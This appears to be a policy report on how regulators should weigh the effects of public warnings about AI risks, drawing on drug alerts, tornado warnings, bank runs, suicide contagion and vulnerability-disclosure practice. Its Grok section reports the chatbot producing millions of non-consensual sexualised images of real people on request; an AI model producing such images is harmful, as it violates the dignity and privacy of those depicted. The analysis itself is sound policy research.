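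In all three cases, the drug roughly doubled a risk, yet the number of people affected was very different.

| Drug and harm | Rate in the comparison group, per 100,000 | Rate with the drug, per 100,000 | Extra cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-generation pill: blood clots in a year | 15 (older pills) | 30 | 15 |
| Vioxx: heart attacks, strokes and similar events in a year | 780 (placebo) | 1,500 | 720 |
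| Antidepressants in under-18s: suicidal thoughts or behaviour during a short trial | 2,000 (placebo) | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The antidepressant figure is the largest partly because it includes suicidal thoughts as well as acts, and none of the young people in the trials died by suicide. A regulator has to consider the severity of cases as well as their number. Vioxx produced almost 50 times as many extra cases as the pill, and most of them were medical emergencies. Patients also had a reasonable alternative, so an early warning would probably have been worth the risk of error.

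### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies to claims about uplift. Suppose a laboratory finds that a chatbot doubles a novice's chance of completing an attack. If 200 novices a year attempt it and 1% would succeed without the chatbot, the chatbot adds two successful attacks a year. If only one in a million would succeed without it, the chatbot adds almost none. Readers can't tell which case applies if a warning mentions only the doubling. A regulator who lacks a reasonable estimate of the original chance should say so.

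A warning can also deprive people of a useful product. After the FDA warned about psychiatric side effects of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, its use in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38%. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* notes that reduced prescribing may have harmed public health, though the researchers could not fully separate the FDA's influence from other causes. Similarly, a small clinic might use an AI chatbot to translate instructions for its patients. If the clinic drops the chatbot after a warning about hacking, the patients lose their translations, while hackers can still use the chatbot.

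What people use instead matters just as much. In Britain, prescriptions of substitute drugs rose by an average of 28% after alerts. Vioxx patients could take another painkiller, but some women who gave up the pill used no contraception. Similarly, a chatbot user worried by a warning might switch to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards. Regulators should therefore say in the notice which uses are still reasonable and, where possible, what to do instead.

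AI warnings are likely to reduce use among people who are not at risk, as the antidepressant warning did among older adults. The effect could be larger for AI, because patients usually respond to a drug alert with a doctor's guidance, while most people can stop using a chatbot without asking anyone. But a developer can see within days whether customers are leaving, and a regulator could ask for those figures and clarify its advice before more of them leave.

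Drug alerts are an imperfect guide to AI warnings because a patient who stops taking a dangerous drug at least avoids its risks, while someone who stops using a chatbot remains just as exposed to attackers who use it. Nobody can exploit news of a pill's clot risk, so the drug studies can help a regulator estimate how many legitimate users a warning might drive away, but not how many misusers it might attract.

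## False alarms, warning fatigue and panic

Officials may withhold a warning they believe would prevent harm because they fear that people will ignore the next one if this one proves false, do far more than it asks, or panic. The evidence for each of these fears is different, though officials often treat them as a single worry. Frequent warnings lose some of their effect, but one false alarm rarely does much damage. Overreaction is common, while panic is rare except in runs on banks, fuel and other things that may run out, where rushing can be sensible.

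### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place, so researchers can compare areas. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 using the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference from the average), a similar tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. False alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did. Forecasters therefore could not save lives by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

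*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) examines whether people ignored warnings, which casualty records do not show. It draws on telephone interviews with 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The estimates imply that a ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%.

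But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern US. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. 58% said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess the warnings.

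The studies may disagree because Trainor's team asked about a recent event, whereas some of Lim's respondents may have been recalling a much older one. False alarms were also so common in Lim's counties, at about 87% of warnings, that the comparison was mostly between high false alarm rates and even higher ones. Trainor's survey had a low response rate of 11%, and nearly a third of respondents were over 65. Counties with many false alarms may also differ from other counties in ways that neither team measured.

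Both teams found that people had little idea how often their local warnings were false. Lim's respondents estimated 39% on average. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who haven't noticed them, unless experience changes habits without anyone keeping count. Trainor and colleagues add that most earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, found no effect. A modest effect seems likely for tornadoes, but the evidence would not justify withholding a well-founded warning.

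### A game about icy roads

In a laboratory, researchers can control the number of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 psychology students play the manager of a road company. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting therefore saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20% (1,000 ÷ 5,000).

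Most students got advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how likely freezing had to be before the program recommended salt. The game lasted 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. A student who always followed the advice would have had these results.

| Chance of freezing needed for a salt recommendation | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
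| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest salting policy gave false alarms almost two-thirds of the time, because a missed freeze cost five times as much as the salt. A regulator that issues almost no false alarms is probably failing to warn about some real dangers.

*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2015) reports that students playing a game trusted advice less, and were less likely to follow it, when 68% of the recommendations were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect was moderate. Telling students the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. But the students played dozens of quick rounds for small prizes, so we can't infer from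 the game how a water company would react to one mistaken notice a year.

### Too many warnings, even accurate ones

People can also tire of real warnings. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked 17 million mobile devices during more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. At first, people moved quickly when an alert sounded. By the summer they moved much less, and the phones' altitude readings gave no sign that people were going to basements instead.

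People's response to alerts faded just as much where there had been few recent false alarms as where there had been many. It faded more where people had spent longer under alert. The researchers estimated that the alerts had prevented casualties equal to 35% to 45% of those recorded, and that people could have avoided another 8% to 15% if they had kept responding as they did in the spring. Four years into the war, Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) describes some residents still rushing to shelters while others ignore the sirens.

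Fatigue was partly reversible. On days when the government also issued a nationwide warning based on specific intelligence, people's response to local alerts was about 50% stronger than usual for that stage of the war. They seem to have responded more because they had a credible reason to think these alerts were different.

Doctors and nurses also experience warning fatigue, from software that warns them about drug interactions or reminds them of overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per appointment. They were also less likely to accept repeated reminders about the same patient. But they did not gradually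 lose interest in newly introduced reminders, which suggests that volume and repetition were more of a problem than familiarity.

Ignoring an alert can be the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the clinicians who dismissed drug-interaction alerts most often, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at greater risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. When a system sends many useless alerts, busy people miss some of the few that matter.

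An AI regulator could easily cause warning fatigue among the security staff of hospitals and utilities. If it sent them a notice about every new jailbreak, most of which would not affect their systems, they would learn to delete the notices. It would do better to combine minor findings in a regular bulletin and keep urgent notices for dangers that need a response that week.

Correct warnings about AI will also often look like false alarms. If a regulator warns that a chatbot can help people attack water companies, and the companies fix their systems, there may be no attack. Many people dismissed the millennium bug as a hoax for the same reason, after programmers had spent years repairing the software. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises agencies to explain what happened. People who understand why a false alarm occurred usually respond just as well to the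 next warning, though repeated false alarms do more damage.

Some invented numbers can be used to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from silence. Suppose 60% of water companies normally act on a notice, and a false alarm cuts this to 55% for each of the next four notices. The regulator loses 20 percentage points of response in total. If it withholds one genuine warning to protect its reputation, it loses all 60. A false alarm would have to reduce the response by much more, or for much longer, to do as much harm, although repeated false alarms could eventually do so.

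### People often do more than officials ask

On 28 March 1979, a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two days later the governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles, roughly 3,500 people, to leave. A survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles had left, around 40 times as many as he had advised to go.

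Some of the difference arose because young children could not leave alone and families travelled together. Most of those who left also said the information was confusing. Officials and engineers were contradicting one another in public about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The average radiation dose to people nearby turned out to be smaller than that from a chest X-ray, so with hindsight few of them needed to go. But staying with relatives for a few days was an easy precaution against a danger that experts could not rule out.

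People responded similarly to the wildfires around Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response*, which covers 580,000 devices, reports that many left areas that had received no warning, possibly adding to traffic on the escape routes. Later messages also had less effect than the first ones, though this may be partly because the people most willing to leave had already gone.

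As with the antidepressant warning, a notice about an AI system will probably also change the behaviour of people it does not address. The regulator can limit this by saying who does not need to act, and why. At Three Mile Island, officials told families four miles away to leave but gave families 12 miles away no convincing explanation of why it was safe to stay.

We can't yet estimate from research on messages about AI risk how large this overreaction would be. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, who read headlines about catastrophic AI risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured opinions, not whether people would cancel a subscription, buy supplies or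 move their savings after an official notice. A regulator could find out cheaply by showing a draft notice to a few hundred people and asking what they would do.

### Panic is rare

People disagree about how often panic occurs partly because they disagree about what the word means. Disaster researchers usually reserve it for cases where frightened people lose their judgement and their concern for others as they try to escape. Many people would also call the flight from Three Mile Island a panic. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) notes that the word is widely used in everyday speech and across several disciplines.

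Panic is uncommon by the narrower definition. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that the Disaster Research Center, which Quarantelli helped to found, has studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance. When it did occur, it usually involved few people, ended quickly and did not spread. Panic tends to require that people believe they are about to die, see their only way out closing and have nobody to help them. This combination is unusual, but a nightclub fire with a blocked exit can produce it.

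Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, argues that panic was rare even in bombed cities. He also discusses the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, where almost everyone below the floors that the planes hit got out alive. A construction worker who had been on the 34th floor described "a mass panic" in the stairwell, but so many people would have been very unlikely to survive if thousands had fought one another on the stairs.

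Some of these researchers think officials' fear of panic does more harm than panic itself. Lanard and Sandman (2005), in *Tsunami Risk Communication*, cite that fear as one reason people received no warning of the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. A few days later, thousands of coastal residents moved to higher ground after warnings of a possible second wave. No wave came, and journalists reported that the residents had panicked. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, writes that fear of panic can also tempt flood and bushfire agencies to play down a threat or delay a warning.

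*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) argues that people in authority can cause panic and panic themselves. The sociologist Kathleen Tierney made a related criticism of the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Exaggerated reports of looting and violence helped persuade the mayor of New Orleans to move police from rescuing people to protecting property.

It is difficult to show how often officials delay warnings because they fear panic. An official who delays may fear panic, doubt the evidence or worry about being blamed, and may not know which mattered most. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive". The research on public behaviour is much stronger, but most of it concerns fires, storms and other dangers that people can see. A warning about an AI system would be less familiar, so the false missile alert in Hawaii is a useful test.

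At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii sent an alert to phones across the state warning of an incoming ballistic missile, telling people to seek shelter and stating that this was not a drill. An emergency worker had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. Governor David Ige learned of the mistake within about two minutes but did not post on Twitter for another 15, partly because he had forgotten his login details.

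Many people thought they were about to die. They gathered their families, hid in bathrooms and garages, and rang relatives to say goodbye. Some drove dangerously fast, and calls overwhelmed emergency lines. Bhavini Murthy and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed about 14,500 tweets from the alert and the 38 minutes after the correction. During the alert, people mostly tried to make sense of the message, check it and pass it on. Afterwards, more people expressed distrust of the authorities or complained that they had not known what to do.

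The alert caused widespread terror but little panic in the researchers' sense. It was an incomplete test of whether warnings cause panic, since a study of tweets misses people too frightened to type, and nobody could flee an island in 20 minutes. Still, it suggests officials should worry less about a stampede and more about having an instruction people can follow and a correction ready to send. The distress a false alarm causes is also a harm, even if everyone behaves well.

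### When it makes sense to run

People in a bank run may be thinking clearly, even though the run can look like panic. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why in 1983. Suppose 100 savers each have £1,000 in a bank that holds £20,000 in cash and £80,000 in sound loans. If the bank had to sell the loans quickly, it would get only £40,000 for them.

As long as no more than 20 savers want their money, everyone is safe. If all 100 ask for it, the bank can raise only £60,000, so the first 60 people get all their money and the last 40 get nothing. Each saver does best to leave their money in the bank if the others do, but to withdraw it quickly if the others are rushing to withdraw theirs. Even someone who knows that a rumour is false has a good reason to withdraw their money if other people believe it.

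In September 2007, the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency funding, and a bank run followed. Deposit insurance then covered the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so someone with £10,000 stood to lose £800 if the bank failed. Customers queued to withdraw their money the next morning. The queues disappeared only after the government guaranteed the deposits, which removed the reason to withdraw before others did. Runs have since become much faster. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, most of whose deposits were above the American insurance limit, withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

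The same applies to fuel and household goods. In May 2021, criminals hacked the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the operator shut the pipeline down. Drivers filled their tanks early, and petrol stations ran dry even in parts of Florida that the pipeline didn't supply.

A regulator can therefore ask whether a warning would make people want something scarce, and whether those who got there first would do better.

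| Warning | What people might rush for | Would it pay to be early? | What would reduce the rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models can break into one named bank | Deposits at that bank | Yes, especially for uninsured balances | A fix before the notice, or a guarantee of deposits |
| AI models can break into many banks | Cash | Yes, if people expect cards and cash machines to fail | Extra cash supplies, and a clear statement about who covers stolen money |
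| AI models can help attack pipelines or power grids | Petrol, batteries and bottled water | Yes, because shops and petrol stations hold limited stocks | Extra deliveries and limits on each purchase |
| A chatbot can help someone make a pathogen | Masks and antibiotics | Yes, until suppliers catch up | Public stockpiles, and advice on who needs treatment |
| Criminals are using AI to clone voices | Nothing scarce | No | No special measures |

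Warnings about banks need the most care, because customers can move money in seconds. If a regulator names one vulnerable bank, its customers can switch to another so easily that even a small chance of trouble is reason enough to leave. If the weakness affects every bank, switching wouldn't help, and customers would rush to withdraw cash instead. Deposit insurance would then help less than usual, because it compensates people when a bank fails but doesn't let them buy food during a week when their cards don't work.

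A notice about bank security should tell customers whether their money is safe, who pays if a thief takes it, and how they can pay for things if a system goes down. The regulator needs those answers from the banks and the central bank before it publishes anything. It could get them in a closed meeting with bank chiefs, but news of the meeting could leak. The run on Northern Rock began when news of a confidential request got out, so officials should have the public statement ready before the meeting starts.

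## Whether a warning prompts copycats

A warning may tempt some people to do what it warns about. Publicity can lead more people to think of a harmful act or choose it over something else, and it can show people who already wanted to do it how. Leaving out the details prevents only the second effect. If a regulator warns that a named photo app will undress pictures of real people, a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate needs no further details.

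The best evidence on copycat effects comes from half a century of research comparing news of suicides with death records. Official warnings about cold medicine and marijuana are closer to what an AI regulator would do, but their effects are harder to measure.

### News of suicides

In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips compared American suicide figures with front-page suicide stories in *The New York Times* from 1947 to 1968. Suicides rose after 26 of 33 stories. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a result that lopsided would have occurred less than once in a thousand tries. The rise was larger after stories that got more publicity and was concentrated in the areas where newspapers had run them, a pattern that a recession or a hard winter would not produce. Phillips called this rise the Werther effect, after a Goethe novel said to have inspired copycat suicides in the 1770s.

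Phillips could not tell whether the people who died had read the stories, and most later researchers have had the same problem. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues combined the 20 studies they considered reliable enough.

| What the media reported | What the researchers counted | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
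|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | +13% | +8% to +18% | 14 |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | +30% | +18% to +44% | 11 |
| Suicide in general | All suicides, for each extra article | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% | 5 |

The celebrity studies typically followed deaths for four weeks. The studies of general reporting typically followed deaths for a day and estimated the effect of a single article, so they don't rule out an effect from weeks of heavy coverage.

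A rough calculation suggests that attention to a celebrity's suicide causes much of the increase in suicides that follows. Suppose a country normally has 1,000 suicides a month, 200 of them by the method the celebrity used. A 30% rise in suicides by that method would add 60 deaths, but a 13% rise overall would add 130, so more than half of the extra deaths would involve other methods. The celebrity's method could explain the whole increase only if it normally accounted for at least 43% of all suicides (13 ÷ 30). The two percentages come from different sets of studies, so the split is only approximate.

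Even the 30% is probably not all due to instruction, because most adults already know of the common methods, and a story can make one of them more prominent without teaching anything new. But the review excluded studies of new methods that had accounted for less than 5% of suicides before the coverage began, and instruction would matter most for those. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites research from Taiwan and Japan linking detailed coverage of such methods to substantial increases in their use. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat 30% as the upper limit on the effect of a notice that teaches readers something new.

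The true averages may also be smaller than those in the table. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs that studies showing an effect were more likely to be published, and in an earlier tally of 55 studies, only 36% found a rise. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviews 108 papers and concludes that most of the research supports a causal link. That is a fair reading, but many of the papers compare totals before and after a story without data on who saw it.

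Vienna offers a test of reduced publicity. Suicides on the city's subway increased in the mid-1980s while newspapers covered them dramatically. In 1987 a suicide-prevention association issued guidelines asking journalists to tone down their reports, and most did. Suicides and attempts on the subway fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year, and stayed low. The numbers were small and there was no comparison city, so chance may have exaggerated the drop. But across Austria, suicides fell most in regions where newspapers worked closely with the association, a pattern that chance is unlikely to explain.

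Other countries have had less success. Only three studies, one Austrian and two Canadian, have measured suicides before and after press guidelines. Scotti Requena and colleagues combined them and found an average fall of 3%, with a range from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The guidelines do, however, change what journalists write. After their release, articles were about a third more likely to leave out the suicide method.

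Stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis, however, seem to reduce suicides. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of killing himself. In 2017 the rapper Logic released a song named after the phone number of the American suicide prevention line. Niederkrotenthaler and others estimated that during the 34 days when the song got most attention, calls to the line rose by 7% and there were about 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%. A notice about sexual deepfakes might describe how victims got pictures taken down and how police traced the people who made them, but nobody has tested whether that would discourage people from making more.

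### Chicken and marijuana

On 15 September 2022 the FDA warned people not to cook chicken in NyQuil, a cold medicine. Boiling a medicine can concentrate it, and the vapour alone can harm the lungs. The agency was responding to what it called a video challenge, but NY1 (2022), a New York news channel, reported that it was unclear whether the video was meant as a challenge or whether anyone had become ill. Snopes' *The 'NyQuil Chicken Challenge' Prompted an FDA Warning* (2022) found no evidence that more than a few people had cooked and eaten the dish.

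The day before the FDA's notice, TikTok users searched for it fewer than five times. By 21 September the app had recorded about 7,000 searches, according to figures TikTok gave Fox News. These figures are weak evidence that the warning created the craze it was meant to stop. TikTok was under criticism for hosting the videos, so it had a reason to show that the interest came from somewhere else. Many people presumably searched because they found the story funny. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, noted that Google searches spiked on 20 September, mostly after news reports about the notice, but had reached a higher peak in January, eight months before it was issued.

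So the notice drew attention to the dish, much of it through press coverage. Search counts can't show whether anyone cooked it as a result. If the FDA made a mistake, it was warning the whole country about something hardly anyone was doing. The warning could have protected very few people, while introducing the idea to millions who had never heard of it.

The US government's campaign against teenage drug use had the opposite problem, since the behaviour was common and nearly every teenager saw the advertisements. The campaign cost nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004, according to *The Best Laid Plans*. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) used four rounds of home interviews with a nationally representative sample of young people from 1999 to 2004. The first round had 8,117 participants and the last had 5,126.

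Most analyses found no effect, but young people who recalled more of the advertisements in the third round were more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth. The researchers concluded that the campaign was unlikely to have helped and may have done some harm. Congress's auditors noted that the unfavourable results over the whole campaign were confined to certain groups, such as girls and the youngest teenagers (quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*). An earlier report on the same evaluation suggested the advertisements had led children to think other children were using marijuana (Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*).

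The study is good evidence that the campaign failed, but only suggestive evidence that it backfired. The interviewers returned to the same people, so they could establish that the advertisements came before the drug use, but they could not assign some teenagers to see more advertisements than others. A 13-year-old who was already curious about marijuana may have paid more attention to the advertisements and remembered more of them. The researchers also tested many outcomes and subgroups, and a few would look bad by chance.

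If the suggested explanation is right, drawing attention to a misuse does more harm when the message implies that the misuse is common. A regulator might write "thousands of students are using this app to undress their classmates" to convey urgency, but some students would take it to mean that the practice is normal.

### Grok and the missing study

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. In December 2025 it became able to edit photographs there, and users began asking it to undress real people. Indicator reported that on 31 December the detection company Copyleaks saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the part of the stream it monitored. That day Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

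*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge in interest to that post. Grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before it and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. At least 1.8 million of the later images sexualised women. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that by 5 January Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, compared with an average of 79 on other leading sites.

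Newspapers and governments were issuing alerts during the same days. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, described a deluge of complaints on 3 January, and authorities in several countries opened investigations. These alerts may have led more people to misuse Grok, but they can't have started the surge if it began on 31 December. Musk's post was closer to a celebrity example than to a warning. Misuse also tends to follow a new tool even without press coverage. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how communities making sexual images of real people formed within months of the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator.

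There are signs that users copied one another. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research group, covers about 1,600 requests made during one hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording, and since the requests were public, anyone could copy another user's. But CIR had to collect them by keyword, which would make the sample more alike than requests in general.

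The condemnation also did not drive users away from Grok. Its share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). That is a gain of 3.8 percentage points, compared with an average of about 1.1 a month over the previous 11 months. The scandal may have drawn attention to the product, or people may have liked the new image tools, most of which have harmless uses.

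Misuse seems to have fallen when X changed the product. The company restricted image requests to paying users on 8 January and banned edits showing real people in revealing clothing a week later. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March in which Grok had made an image. About 3% produced non-consensual sexual images of real people. We can't compare this directly with January's figure of at least 41%, which was a share of posts and used a broader definition. Still, the number of images dropped significantly after X imposed the first limit, while the story was on front pages around the world. Blocking the requests appears to have mattered more than publicity.

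No published study has isolated the effect of an official or press warning on misuse of a named AI system. The closest is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against sharing deepfake pornography, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for it, shut down. The researchers tracked three other sites and used each site's ordinary pornography sections to predict how many deepfake posts it would have had without these events. One site had 737 more deepfake posts a week than predicted, and the request board on 4chan had about 3,300 more.

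The study examined a law and a shutdown, not a warning, and many of the new posters may have been MrDeepfakes users moving to another site. On one of the sites, the increase had begun weeks before the vote. The study shows that publicity about a crackdown did not suppress the activity overall, but it does not show that the publicity recruited anyone. Some misusers follow such news closely. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found forum members discussing how the new law covers platforms and people who share the images, but not people who request them or teach others to make them.

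Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro withheld the names of two of the sites because publicity could bring them visitors and raise them in search results. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, made the same choice in September 2025, when it announced a formal warning to a company that runs two of the world's most visited "nudify" sites. It said it did not name the company to avoid promoting it. Enforcement can still work when a name is withheld. eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* reports that after a later direction to another provider, that service and two associated ones restricted access for Australians. But a school reading the announcement doesn't learn which sites to block, so the regulator would have to tell schools separately.

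### Which kinds of misuse people might copy

Sexual deepfakes resemble the suicide and drug cases in the ways that affect imitation. Someone with no skill can make one on impulse and see the result in seconds, before having time to reconsider. Cloning a relative's voice to ask for money takes more planning, but a novice could do it in an evening. An attack on a regional water supply would take months of work, and few people briefly tempted by a news story would stay interested that long.

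As an invented example, suppose a warning reaches 10 million people and tempts 1,000 of them to try what it describes. If that is making a deepfake with an app that hasn't been fixed, nearly all of them will succeed. If it is a complicated attack, perhaps only one will persist and succeed. That one attack could do far more damage than all the deepfakes, so a weak copycat effect doesn't make a warning safe. Researchers can't estimate this risk from the suicide studies, because such studies can detect a 13% change in thousands of deaths but not a change in something that almost never happens.

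Even patient attackers can also miss options until someone else points them out. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote in a memo that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how simply they could be made. A journalist later found the memo on a computer in Kabul. Al-Qaeda then started a biological weapons programme, though it is not known to have produced a usable weapon.

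We can't infer from one memo how often this happens, and Zawahiri may have simplified the story. But the memo is direct evidence that attention alone can influence a planner, much as news of a software flaw can lead hackers to look for it. Al-Qaeda became interested because of the claim that the weapons were easy to make. An AI regulator will be tempted to stress ease, since often the whole reason for the warning is that a novice could now do something. The water company needs to know that, but the general public usually doesn't.

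### Warnings as advertisements

Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts and inflates a company's claims about its own technology. Critics had made a similar complaint in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse and got headlines around the world. OpenAI released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 signatories of a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). The letter may well be right and its signatories sincere, but it also promotes these companies' products to potential customers as powerful.

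An official warning could advertise a dangerous capability more convincingly than the company's own marketing, because the regulator has nothing to sell. In experiments published in 1996, the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels made students more interested in violent films and television programmes. Choosing a film is very different from choosing a chatbot, but the participants were randomly assigned different labels, so the labels caused the difference in interest.

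A warning can advertise a model's strengths or its weaknesses, which attract different users. If a regulator announces that a model finds software flaws better than any rival, a bank that wants to test its own systems may buy it. If the regulator announces that the model's filters don't work, that will interest criminals rather than the bank. The regulator can limit both effects by leaving out superlatives and, where true, saying that several other models can do the same thing.

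The objection is a good reason to avoid words like "unprecedented", but regulators should still issue a warning when someone needs the information. They should not, however, count on a warning to punish a developer. If the publicity wins the company more business than it loses, only a fine or a restriction on the product will give the company a reason to change.

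## How much technical detail to publish

Leaving the method out of a public warning does little to stop a teenager with a deepfake app, but it can delay someone planning a more difficult attack. It can also prevent honest readers from checking the claim or fixing the fault. Software researchers have argued about this trade-off for decades, and most now keep a flaw private for a fixed period before publishing it. Biologists had a harder argument in 2011 over publishing details of a modified flu virus, because they could not issue a fix for it. American government auditors faced the same trade-off with AI in November 2026, when they published a report on attack plans written by chatbots.

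### How software researchers disclose a flaw

Suppose a researcher finds that anyone can change the settings of a water pump controller without a password. Coordinated disclosure would usually go as follows.

1. The researcher privately sends the manufacturer a description of the flaw, with enough evidence to reproduce it.
2. The researcher tells the manufacturer when the description will become public.
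3. The manufacturer writes a fix, tests it and releases it to customers.
4. The researcher publishes the description, ideally after customers have had time to install the fix. If the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher usually publishes anyway.

A researcher who gets no reply from a manufacturer can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that its staff first try to verify the report. They may turn down a valid report if the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they accept it, they contact the manufacturer and start planning a public notice.

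Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows more time than CERT/CC. The table compares CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* with Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

| Situation | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| The maker releases a fix in time | Publication on the deadline, or on another date agreed with the maker | Details 30 days after the fix |
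| No fix by the deadline | Publication anyway | Publication anyway, unless the maker can finish within 14 more days |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Probably earlier, with no set number of days | 7 days to release a fix, or 10 with a grace period; details 30 days after a timely fix |

CERT/CC may also wait longer if the fix requires changing a shared technical standard. It publishes even when there is no fix because, in its experience, researchers who don't expect orderly publication often release the flaw themselves to force the manufacturer to act. CERT/CC includes manufacturers' statements even when they dispute its assessment, like a regulator that prints the developer's response beside its warning.

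In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing flaws before anyone had fixed them. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). The announcement is mainly for companies that build on other companies' software. A phone manufacturer, for example, may not know that its chip supplier has a fix that the manufacturer should be passing on to customers.

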